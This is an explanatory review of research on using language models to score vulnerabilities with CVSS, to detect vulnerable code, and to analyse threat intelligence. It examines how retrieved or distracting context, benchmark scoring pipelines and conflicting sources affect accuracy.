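Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

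If there is no impact, the score is 0. When Scope is Changed, the formula uses a different impact equation, multiplies the total by 1.08, and assigns larger numbers to Low and High privileges.

CVE-2024-46958 is a flaw in the Nextcloud desktop program that could let anyone read or change synchronised files. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its official ratings. An attacker can reach it over the network, the attack is not complex, and it needs no privileges or user interaction. Scope is Unchanged, the impact on confidentiality and integrity is High, and the impact on availability is None.

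Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 1) ≈ 5.18

The total is 9.06, which rounds up to 9.1. Scores of 9.0 and above are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

The original bug report describes folder permissions changing during synchronisation but doesn't explain how an attacker would reach the files. Pan and colleagues point out that Local, Adjacent and Network are all plausible attack vectors. With Local, the score falls to 7.7, which is High rather than Critical. Nextcloud is a cloud storage service, which is a good reason to choose Network, so adding one sentence about the product to the prompt could change the severity rating.

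### A small model with and without a calculator

In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (October 2026), Dixit, Dong and Li tested Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model from 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters. They gave it the descriptions of 2,000 vulnerabilities from 2024 and asked for the eight metrics, the score and the severity. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no solved examples.

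The score that the model wrote matched its own metrics in only 3.4% of cases. Its severity label matched its own score in 37.0%. Calculating the severity from the metrics therefore made a large difference:

| Method | Severity correct |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, severity as written | 20.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, severity calculated from its metrics | 43.5% |
| Classifier based on word counts, severity calculated | 65.3% |
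| Fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, severity calculated | 69.6% |

Much of the improvement from 20.8% to 43.5% came from removing false Critical ratings. The model had rated 62.4% of the vulnerabilities Critical, compared with 13.3% in the NVD. But 43.5% is still poor, because always answering "Medium" would have been right for 47.5% of the sample. The model got all eight metrics right for only 2.4% of the vulnerabilities, and calculating the score from the metrics doesn't correct them. The calculated scores differed from the official ones by an average of 2.08 points, compared with 1.58 for the scores the model had written.

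Fine-tuning on about 40,000 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 raised the share of vulnerabilities with all eight metrics correct to 48.0%. It also nearly eliminated the mismatch between metrics and scores, probably because the model had seen many examples of the two together. The classifier based on word counts was only about 4 points behind on severity and took minutes to train.

Dixit and colleagues didn't test larger models or add reference material to the prompt, so their study is evidence for training and calculation rather than for prompt augmentation. The best models of late 2026 can probably do this arithmetic, but code does it reliably with very little compute, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

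### Facts that the description leaves out

Even the fine-tuned model did worse on shorter descriptions. On the full test of 36,325 vulnerabilities, it got the severity right for 61.7% of the quarter with the shortest descriptions and about 74% of the half with the longest. Some descriptions contain almost no information. The one for CVE-2024-0057 amounts to a list of three Microsoft products and the words "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability".

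Privileges Required was the hardest metric for the model, accounting for 38% of the cases in which it got exactly one metric wrong. For example, the description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions a "malicious user" who creates an account through a "remote administrative service". NVD analysts rated the privileges required as high, which gave a score of 7.2, while the model rated them as none, which gave 9.8. Dixit and colleagues consider both readings reasonable. They also note that human analysts can read the original advisory, which the model didn't have.

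The missing fact may be in the source code. CoSA, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, looks for it there, starting from a function already known to be vulnerable:

1. A program converts the whole code repository into a graph that records which functions call which others. It keeps only those within a set number of calls of the vulnerable function, in either direction.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the vulnerable function and notes any facts relevant to each metric. It also chooses which neighbouring functions to read next, and the program drops the rest.
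3. GPT-4.1 repeats this for each function it has chosen. Functions that lead to the vulnerable one are evidence of how an attacker could reach it, so they inform Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and User Interaction. Functions that it calls inform the three impact metrics. Both directions inform Scope.
4. Working inwards from the outermost functions, GPT-4.1 condenses its notes into a short summary for each metric.
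5. A small model trained on scored vulnerabilities reads the summaries and predicts the metrics. The formula then gives the severity.

Jiang and colleagues show why this is needed with CVE-2020-21050, a flaw in an image-processing library called libsixel. The vulnerable function decodes GIF data already in memory, so someone who saw only that function might choose Local. But a function further up the call chain has an option to skip certificate checks on web connections. This suggests the library can fetch images from the internet, which supports the official rating of Network.

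CoSA got the severity right for 47.2% of the test vulnerabilities. Jiang and colleagues report improvements of 14.4% over the best model that saw only the vulnerable function and 36.8% over the best prompted language model. Both figures are relative:

| Method | Severity correct | CoSA's gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted directly | 33.3% | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder, several prompted agents in turn | 34.5% | 12.7 |
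| UniXcoder, trained on the vulnerable function only | 41.3% | 6.0 |
| CoSA | 47.2% | – |

The 36.8% gain is over the Qwen agents, although the paper's conclusion describes it as a gain over direct prompting. The relative gain over the best directly prompted model is about 42%.

The 6-point gain over UniXcoder is the fairest measure of the added context's effect, because CoSA's best version uses the same small model. Judging from the percentages, CoSA got 119 of 252 answers right across three test sets of 84, and UniXcoder got 104, a difference that could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues found that context helped in all nine combinations of models they tried, which is encouraging, but they used the same test vulnerabilities each time.

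Surprisingly, the context made predictions less accurate for Attack Vector, the metric in the libsixel example. CoSA got it right 67.9% of the time, compared with 73.4% for UniXcoder. The gains were mainly in User Interaction, Attack Complexity and the impact metrics. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask a large language model for ratings based on the finished summaries, so it is unclear how much the summaries would help without a model trained to use them.

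### Scoring rules and past cases

Some ratings depend on conventions that a model may not infer from the definitions. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves a malicious script on a website, and the script runs in other visitors' browsers. Under the official CVSS guidance, Scope is always Changed for these flaws, because the weakness is in the server and the damage is in the browser. Pan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 the official definition of each metric, but even the best of the three got Scope right in only 11 of 72 such cases. In one case, the model's answer described the attack correctly but rated Scope as Unchanged, on the grounds that the server and the web page belonged to the same application.

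When the prompt also contained similar solved examples from the official CVSS guide, the number of correct answers rose to 59 out of 72. A trained classifier got all 72 right. One sentence stating the rule might have worked as well as the examples, but Pan and colleagues don't report trying that.

Past cases can also help when a report leaves out the impact. The report for CVE-2024-6064, a memory flaw in the media software GPAC, shows that the program crashes but not what an attacker could gain. A similar GPAC flaw from 2022 has the same three impact ratings, so an analyst who knew the earlier case could make a good guess at the ratings for this one.

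Pan and colleagues compared ways of supplying this knowledge using 6,446 bug reports they collected from GitHub, training on the older ones and testing on the newest tenth. Their own system, EAVA, summarises long code extracts and screenshots in the report and adds a description of the affected project. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then identifies clues, writes out its reasoning and assigns a value to each metric.

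| Method | Average F1 for the eight metrics | F1 for severity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with official examples | 0.781 | 0.405 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with official examples | 0.778 | 0.572 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with retrieved past cases | 0.794 | 0.584 |
| proEVA, an earlier trained classifier | 0.831 | 0.587 |
| EAVA | 0.874 | 0.672 |

Retrieved past cases did little better than the official examples, even though each case came with an explanation of its rating. The fine-tuned model scored 9 points higher on severity than this retrieval setup, with about a ninth as many parameters. This is plausible because rating severity depends on conventions, and fine-tuning uses thousands of past ratings while the prompt contained only one example for each possible value. A prompt with more examples might have narrowed the gap.

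Added facts about the case still helped the fine-tuned model. Its F1 for severity was 0.672 with the project description, screenshot summaries and code summaries. It fell to 0.646 without the project description, 0.658 without the screenshot summaries and 0.634 without the code summaries. These are modest differences on a test of about 645 reports.

### Evidence for each rating

EAVA shows its clues and reasoning for every metric because a score alone is hard to check. An analyst can compare the quoted clues with the vulnerability report. After choosing a value, EAVA also retrieves similar past vulnerabilities, which support the rating without influencing it.

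To train EAVA to write explanations, Pan and colleagues gave a language model the correct rating for each metric and asked it to explain why that rating was right. Experts checked 400 of the 51,568 explanations and approved 391. A version of EAVA trained to give ratings without explanations scored only 0.566 for severity, so the explanations seem to improve accuracy. However, a model trained on explanations written to fit a known answer may also learn to argue for wrong answers.

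Eight security practitioners then used EAVA's output to rate 40 vulnerabilities, or 320 metrics in total. EAVA was right on 284 metrics, and the practitioners found its evidence useful for 275 of those. Of the 36 it got wrong, the practitioners corrected 12 and chose a wrong value for the other 24.

Pan and colleagues conclude that EAVA is unlikely to mislead people, but the practitioners failed to correct two-thirds of its errors. The researchers attribute 18 of these 24 cases to insufficient public information or a questionable official rating, which may be fair, since databases often disagree about ratings. But nobody rated the vulnerabilities without EAVA's help, so we can't tell from the study whether the evidence made the practitioners more or less accurate.

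The practitioners also rated the evidence for wrong answers as highly factual, though less relevant and less complete. In these answers, EAVA usually described the flaw correctly but misapplied the CVSS criteria or gave evidence too general to support a particular value. An analyst therefore has to check that a quotation supports the rating, because checking only that it is in the report won't catch most of these mistakes.

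### Rescoring for a particular product

The base score describes a vulnerability in general, but the danger also depends on how an organisation uses the software. Suppose a flaw scores 9.8 because all three impacts are High. If one product runs the affected software with so few privileges that each impact is Low, the score for that product is 7.3.

Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of adjustment at IBM in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*. They had security experts rescore vulnerabilities from 2025 for specific products and services. The models received the original ratings and had to produce the new scores. A result of 1 means no error, and each point of average error on the ten-point CVSS scale subtracts 0.1. CyberPal 2.0 is IBM's family of models fine-tuned for security.

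| Starting model | Standard version | CyberPal 2.0 version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.783 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.825 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.740 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.738 | 0.834 |

The best result, 0.834, corresponds to an average error of about 1.7 points, which is often enough to change the severity. Levi and colleagues don't report how well a program would do by returning the original score unchanged. If the experts' changes averaged 1.7 points or less, that program would do at least as well as the best model.

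Some of the gain from fine-tuning may also come from better formatting, because an answer without a final score counted as an error of 10 points. If gpt-oss-20b left out the score in about one in nine answers and otherwise did as well as CyberPal, it would get 0.738. Missing scores could also explain why the standard 14B model did worse than the 4B one.

The test doesn't show how much the deployment details help, because Levi and colleagues compared models but didn't run the same model with and without those details. A useful follow-up would add the details one at a time, such as whether the service is open to the internet and what privileges it has, and check whether only the relevant metrics change.

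### Retrieved knowledge for finding flaws in code

All these methods assume that someone has already found the vulnerability. Du, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Vul-RAG*, used retrieved knowledge for the earlier question of whether a piece of code is vulnerable at all. Their system works like this:

1. A language model reads past vulnerabilities and their fixes. For each one, it records what the code was meant to do, what caused the flaw and how the developers fixed it.
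2. When given a new function, the model summarises what it does, and a search finds past cases in code with a similar purpose.
3. For each case, the model checks whether the new function has the same cause and lacks the fix. It stops when it finds a match, and if none of the cases match, it calls the function safe.

The test used pairs of functions from the Linux kernel, one vulnerable and one repaired. The two can be almost identical. In one pair, the repair only moves one statement so that it runs while a lock is held. Pairwise accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both functions correctly, so random guessing gets 25% and always answering "vulnerable" gets zero.

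Du and colleagues report that Vul-RAG improved pairwise accuracy by 110% in relative terms over earlier detectors. It also did better than GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with retrieved code. But absolute scores are low. In a later version of the test, with 586 pairs, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 32%.

*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, June 2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B got 26%, matching the original result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 22% instead of 30%, but it ran out of memory on 21 pairs, so that comparison isn't reliable. Newer models, including some trained for step-by-step reasoning, levelled off at about 30%, only 5 points above guessing.

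Kaniewski and colleagues conclude that more capable models alone don't substantially improve the results. This conclusion may be too broad, since they tested no proprietary models and most of the models they did test had 32 billion parameters or fewer. They also kept the original collection of past cases, which may be what limits the results. A description of a past flaw can fit both the vulnerable function and its repaired version, so the model still has to find the small difference between them.

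The retrieved knowledge may be more useful to people than to language models. In a user study by Du and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of people checking code by hand from 60% to 77%.

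## When added text makes answers worse, and how that is measured

Added text can lower accuracy even when it is true. Llama 3 8B answered slightly fewer vulnerability questions correctly with plain RAG than with nothing added, and GPT-5 was less accurate at attribution when given plain search results. Added text can distract the model from evidence already in the prompt. For example, if an analyst supplies a log showing a login from an unfamiliar address and a program adds three pages about ransomware, the model may write mostly about ransomware and barely mention the login. Added text can also look like the answer but concern something else, such as the record of the first MOVEit flaw when the question is about the second.

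### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple form of distraction in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put a statement in front of unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is" and gave the combined text to small open models. The table shows how the statement changed the raw score that a model converts into a probability for "Berlin".

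| Statement in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth (e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10). In this example, an unrelated sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" nearly as much as a false one about Munich.

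Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model predicts the next one. When the extra sentence was present, these heads attended more to it and less to the question. Their support for "Berlin" fell mainly because they carried over less information from the question. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The models they traced had at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

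Larger reasoning models have the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to 11 existing tests. With a random document in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 84.4% to 72.0%. On MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine several documents, a random document lowered its score by only 3 points, but a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it lowered the score from 84.0% to 33.0%. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost less than 5 points in the same test, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

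That study's headline result, a drop of up to 80%, is less informative because it is a relative change in a harmonic mean, which one very low score can sharply lower. For the small model with the 80.6% drop, the score on one task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. If that one score had stayed at 10.2%, the drop would have been about 43%.

### Passages that look relevant

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, found a way to measure how misleading a passage is. They ask a model to answer a question from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. For a passage that doesn't contain the answer:

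distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A value of 0.9 means that the model has a 90% chance of trying to answer from a useless passage. Amiraz and colleagues call passages above 0.8 hard and those below 0.2 weak. They then put one of each kind beside a passage that did contain the answer. Three of the seven models they tested show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy with the right passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
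|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

Adding a hard distractor to the prompt lowered the seven models' scores by 6 to 12 points, even though the prompt also contained the right answer. In one example, the question was which film the song "On the Road Again" comes from. One passage gave the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The other called it a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. A threat report that names an early suspect and later clears it could cause the same mistake.

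Better search doesn't remove the problem. Among passages without the answer, those from stronger search systems were more distracting on average, and reranking made the top results even more distracting. A good search usually returns a useless passage only if it looks a lot like an answer. Reranking can still be worthwhile because it also finds the right passage more often.

### Whether the prompt contains enough to answer

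A relevant passage may not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. For the question "Which version fixes CVE-2023-36934?", a record that gives 2023.0.4 as the fixed version is sufficient, but the record of the other MOVEit flaw is not, even if its wording is similar. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it without an answer key, but an outdated record can also count as sufficient.

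Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels of whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 test cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three general datasets in the same way. Even with sufficient context, the models they tested usually gave more wrong answers than refusals. With insufficient context, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these correct answers came from training, while others were good guesses or combined the passage with information from training. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

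Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since retrieval lets a model answer more questions correctly. But when the search returns the wrong record, the model may answer a question it would otherwise have declined, which is dangerous.

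Strict instructions can cause the opposite problem. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that was told to answer only from the supplied passages. It got 77.6% of answers right with retrieved passages, compared with 83.7% when it had none and could use its own knowledge. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer all 147 times. The test had only 37 distinct questions, so the 6-point gap is uncertain, but the refusals clearly follow from the instruction. A security team might prefer a refusal to a fix version recalled from memory, if someone then looks up the answer.

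Adding too little text can also make an answer incomplete. In *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on questions whose answers are lists. Adding one retrieved passage left precision almost unchanged (32.4% to 31.3%) but cut recall from 30.0% to 14.0%. The model probably treated the passage as complete and left out items it would otherwise have listed. With ten passages, recall recovered to 29.6% and precision rose to 39.0%. An analyst who supplies one report and asks which groups use a technique could get a similarly incomplete list.

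### Explaining malware from VirusTotal reports

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (Ng and Milani Fard, 2026) tested whether retrieval helps when the main evidence is already in the prompt. The dataset has 1,702 VirusTotal reports, which record what malicious programs did, such as the system functions they called and the Windows registry changes they made. Three models had to explain each program's behaviour in ten sections, including a verdict, the evidence, the malware family and recommended actions.

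The models received either the report alone or the report with retrieved passages. The passages came from 26 documents covering ATT&CK, research and guidance, VirusTotal's documentation, malware families and CVEs. Ng and Milani Fard tried a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and a larger one from OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large. They set the similarity threshold at a permissive 0.5 to expose any distraction caused by the passages.

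They scored the explanations with BERTScore, which compares two texts using embeddings of their words. It matches each word in the explanation to the most similar word in a reference text and averages the similarities to get a form of precision. Matching each reference word to the explanation in the same way gives recall, and F1 combines the two. The reference texts were GPT-5.1's own explanations, written without retrieval.

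| Model | Report alone | Retrieval with the small embedding model | Retrieval with the larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS (21B) | 0.8407 | 0.8184 | 0.8493 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8617 | 0.8583 | 0.8582 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0000 | 0.8778 | 0.9047 |

The scores in Ng and Milani Fard's study don't support their conclusion that retrieval frequently makes explanations worse. GPT-5.1 scores 1.0000 without retrieval because the test compares its answers with themselves. Any change counts as a loss, so if a retrieved ATT&CK page helped GPT-5.1 correct a wrong technique number, its score would fall. A second run without retrieval would probably also score below 1, since models rarely write the same long text twice. If that run scored 0.90, the score of 0.9047 with the larger embedding model would not be evidence of harm.

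For the other two models, the score measures how closely they resemble GPT-5.1. GPT OSS lost 0.022 with the small embedding model and gained 0.009 with the larger one, while DeepSeek-R1 lost about 0.003 with either. Ng and Milani Fard treat differences as small as 0.01 to 0.02 as meaningful, and by that standard only the first of these four changes is large enough to matter.

Similarity is also a weak measure of accuracy. Explanations that follow the same ten headings will look alike whatever they say about the malware. In a long text, a wrong IP address barely affects the similarity score, even when the mistake is serious.

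The study shows that retrieved passages changed the explanations and that the choice of embedding model mattered. The two GPT OSS scores with retrieval differ by 0.031. The study gives little evidence that these 26 documents brought the other models closer to GPT-5.1. Ng and Milani Fard argue that explaining malware mostly means picking out signals from the report. That is plausible for the evidence section, but outside knowledge could still help name the malware family or the attack techniques.

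In a fair test, experts would check each claim against the report and reliable outside sources without knowing which prompt produced it. They would score the sections separately, because retrieval may help with some and harm others. The test would also need a repeat run without retrieval, a run with a stricter search threshold, and a run with unrelated text of the same length. The run with unrelated text would help separate the effect of the passages' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

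### A better prompt mistaken for better context

The choice of baseline can also make added context look helpful. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models look for undisclosed vulnerabilities in a real program. Some runs included a map of how the program's functions call one another. Their main result was that severity-weighted findings rose by 20% to 86% for three cheaper models and by only 2% for GPT-5.5.

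However, the runs with the map also used a more detailed prompt than the baseline, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge. They tested that prompt without the map too, which gives a better comparison. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs, with the cost per run in brackets.

| Model | Detailed prompt alone | With the code map | With general project files |
|---|---|---|---|
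| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 ($108) | 80.0 ($107) | 84.0 ($111) |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 ($20) | 87.0 ($5) | 69.0 ($7) |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 ($71) | 42.0 ($24) | 31.5 ($13) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) | 17.5 ($0.25) |

Only Gemma found more with the map, and all four models found fewer with general project files such as documentation and configuration. The added context may not explain GLM-5.1's large drop. Its runs with the detailed prompt alone cost three to five times as much as its other runs, so it may have done far more work in them for some other reason. For GPT-5.5 and Gemma, costs were similar across runs and the differences were only 2.5 to 6.5 findings. These differences may be chance, because a model's count could shift by a third between identical runs.

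### Security benchmark scores

Even a sound comparison can produce a misleading number if the scoring program misreads the answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security benchmarks with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, using ten models. They examined nine settings, including the wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, the rule for extracting an answer from the model's text, and the treatment of unreadable answers. The questions stayed the same. They found 15 recurring problems, some of which had enormous effects:

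| Problem | Model and benchmark | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation stopped at the first line break | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Answers could have at most five tokens | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Unreadable answers didn't count | Gemma-4, CVE-to-CWE task in CTI-Bench | 100.0% | 0.2% |

Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were right, so scoring only readable answers would give it 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong is more honest, but the resulting 0.2% isn't a good measure of its knowledge either. With consistent settings throughout, it scored 70.9%.

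The model rankings also changed when Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings wherever the tasks allowed it. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

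Typical effects were much smaller than the extremes. Different extraction rules changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. Switching prompting styles changed scores on one task by a median of 7 points, which is still as large as many reported gains from added context.

Testing the same model with and without context under the same settings removes some of this uncertainty, but the context can also change the form of the answers. Suppose a model is right in 70% of the answers that the scoring program can read. Without context, 8% of its answers are unreadable, and with a few solved examples in the prompt, only 1% are. Its score rises from 64.4% to 69.3%, although the examples have not improved its knowledge of security. A long passage could lower the score if it led to longer answers that were cut off at the length limit.

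A reported gain of a few points is hard to interpret without the share of unreadable answers in each condition. Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing that share and keeping the models' raw output so that others can rescore it. They didn't test retrieval or repeat each run, so their results don't give a margin of error for other studies.

### Deciding whether to retrieve

Simple rules can sometimes determine what to add to a prompt. If a question contains a CVE number, the program can look it up, and if an analyst wants a summary of a log already in the prompt, field definitions may be enough. For less obvious cases, many systems first have the model answer without added text, then retrieve text only if the model's confidence is low.

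Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested such confidence gates on general questions with two Qwen3 models. They define the rescue rate as the share of questions that retrieval changes from wrong to right, and the harm rate as the share it changes from right to wrong:

accuracy with retrieval = accuracy without it + rescue rate − harm rate

A perfect gate would retrieve text whenever it corrects a wrong answer (a rescue) and never when it makes a right answer wrong (a harm). Its accuracy would exceed that of always retrieving or never retrieving, whichever is better, by the smaller of the rescue and harm rates.

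With five Wikipedia passages, the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on one set of trivia questions rose only from 54.1% to 55.5%. Retrieval corrected 14.7% of the answers but made 13.2% wrong that had been right. A gate that chose perfectly when to retrieve could have gained about 13 points, while the actual gate gained about 5. When the passages came from small collections that usually contained the answer, retrieval corrected 33.7% of the answers and made only 3.7% wrong, so always retrieving was nearly as good as using the gate.

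The gate also takes time, because the model has to write an answer before the search starts. In the Wikipedia test, this took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving and reading one passage. To be faster than always retrieving one passage, the gate would have to skip retrieval for more than 107/132, or about 81%, of the questions.

Using a model's confidence to decide whether to search is particularly risky in security, because facts change. A model that learned the old Defense Evasion tactic would still answer with high confidence, so the gate would skip the search that could correct it. Questions about catalogue entries, software versions and address reputation should probably trigger a look-up regardless of confidence.

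A system can also search every time and then discard what it doesn't need. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose among ten retrieved passages or reject them all. Averaged over three tests, Alpaca-7B, a weak model from 2023, scored 18.0 with all ten passages and 20.8 with the selected ones. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 34.2 with all ten and 33.4 with the selected ones, so filtering gave that model less to read but didn't improve its answers.

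After retrieval, the system still has to decide whether to answer. Joren and colleagues predicted which answers would be wrong by combining the model's own confidence with a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. They then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. In the better cases, this raised the share of correct answers among those the system gave by 2% to 10%, though for one model and dataset the label brought no improvement.

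A team can choose between these methods by running a few hundred of its own questions with and without retrieval and counting the rescues and harms. Dong and colleagues used 400 questions in their pilot test. A gate is worth building only if both rescues and harms are common, because the team can always retrieve if harms are rare and leave retrieval out if rescues are rare.

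## Conflicting, outdated and planted intelligence

A retrieved passage can cover the right vulnerability and answer the question but still be wrong. Security companies publish conflicting accounts of the same attack, reports go out of date, and anyone can post a false one. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng and colleagues, first version September 2025) examines how language models handle such material. It is separate from the study of ATT&CK labels by Meng, Jiang and colleagues, and the "vulnerabilities" in its title are weaknesses in the models' reasoning, not software flaws. Meng and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the intelligence itself, which changes quickly and is scattered across conflicting sources, rather than general model problems such as hallucination.

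### Finding and sorting the failures

Meng and colleagues tested eight general models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven models built for security work. The 28 tasks covered adding context to raw evidence, attributing attacks, predicting what attackers will do next and recommending defences. Each task had between 900 and 4,100 test items, drawn from four existing benchmarks and public sources such as the NVD, VirusTotal and vendors' advisories. The researchers prompted the models to use only the supplied material and to ask for more context if the evidence was insufficient.

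Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers needed a way to find the failures and then sort them by cause:

1. A program scores each answer by its similarity to a reference text, such as an official advisory, and groups answers with similar scores into bands.
2. People check a few answers in each band to learn which scores usually mean failure. The program labels the rest, and people check the borderline ones. They read fewer than 1.5% of the answers.
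3. People read a sample of the failures and draft a list of causes. A language model sorts the other failures, and people read those that don't fit and add causes until no new ones appear.
4. GPT-5, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each assign a cause to every failure, see one another's choices and choose again. People decide the cases where the models disagree or change their answers, which are fewer than 1.8% of the total.

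This produced 15 causes in three classes, which Meng and colleagues call spurious correlation, contradictory knowledge and constrained generalisation.

### Patch Tuesday, Exchange and MOVEit

Spurious correlation means treating things that appear together as if they were connected. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one day a month, Patch Tuesday, and its advisories can list dozens of CVEs. When a threat report cited one of them, the PrintNightmare flaw (CVE-2021-34527), GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all the listed CVEs in the same campaign. Shared infrastructure can lead to the same kind of error. Two campaigns against F5 network devices used the same public attack script and, for a while, IP addresses from the same hosting company. The researchers' system attributed both to one group, although the malware and the targeted industries differed.

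This class also includes bias in the choice of sources. The system's search relied mainly on English-language feeds from North American companies, so it missed reports that attackers in Southeast Asia were exploiting an Android flaw, CVE-2023-20963. Even if every document it found was accurate, the model had incomplete information.

Contradictory knowledge covers failures that arise when sources disagree. In 2021, a group called Hafnium broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Some advisories said that Microsoft's patches fully dealt with the threat, while others warned that web shells could remain after patching. Given both kinds of advisory, a system using the open model Qwen overestimated how much the patches protected servers. The advisories may not really conflict, since a patch can close a hole without removing what an attacker has already installed. It would be more useful for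 the system to check whether the break-in came before the patch than to choose one advisory over the other.

Some sources contradict each other because one is out of date. Attackers made little use of the Windows flaw Zerologon (CVE-2020-1472) at first, and many datasets listed it as low risk. Ransomware gangs later used it widely. If the prompt contains both the early and late assessments without dates, the model can't determine which one replaced the other. Sources can also score the same flaw differently. One rated an Exchange flaw, CVE-2021-26855, as Critical, while another used its own risk model and rated it Medium. The system's forecasts of whether attackers would exploit it then varied from run to run.

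Constrained generalisation means forcing something new into a familiar pattern. One campaign combined habits of two known groups with a new way of moving between machines. The system attributed the campaign to the group it most resembled, when it should have reported that the campaign might be the work of someone new. The researchers also counted advice that ignores local conditions as constrained generalisation. For Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging program Log4j, a model prioritised upgrading, but in some companies the upgrade conflicted with custom plugins and crashed applications.

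The system failed in all three ways when it analyzed the MOVEit attack. It first treated the SQL injection as a general attack on Microsoft web servers and missed the MOVEit flaw. It then attributed the thefts to the group Silence because of a link to the Truebot downloader, although later evidence pointed only to CL0P. It also underestimated the damage because it assumed an ordinary ransomware attack with one victim, when the thefts had spread through suppliers, such as the payroll company Zellis, to their customers, including the BBC. Meng and colleagues warn that an early error can be treated as fact in later stages, which makes it hard to correct.

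Human labellers most often attributed the failures to unfamiliar attack patterns (23.1%), conflicting reports (22.3%) and a bias towards attack types common in the training data (21.8%). The shares for all 15 causes add up to about 148% because one failure can have several causes.

### Changing details that shouldn't matter

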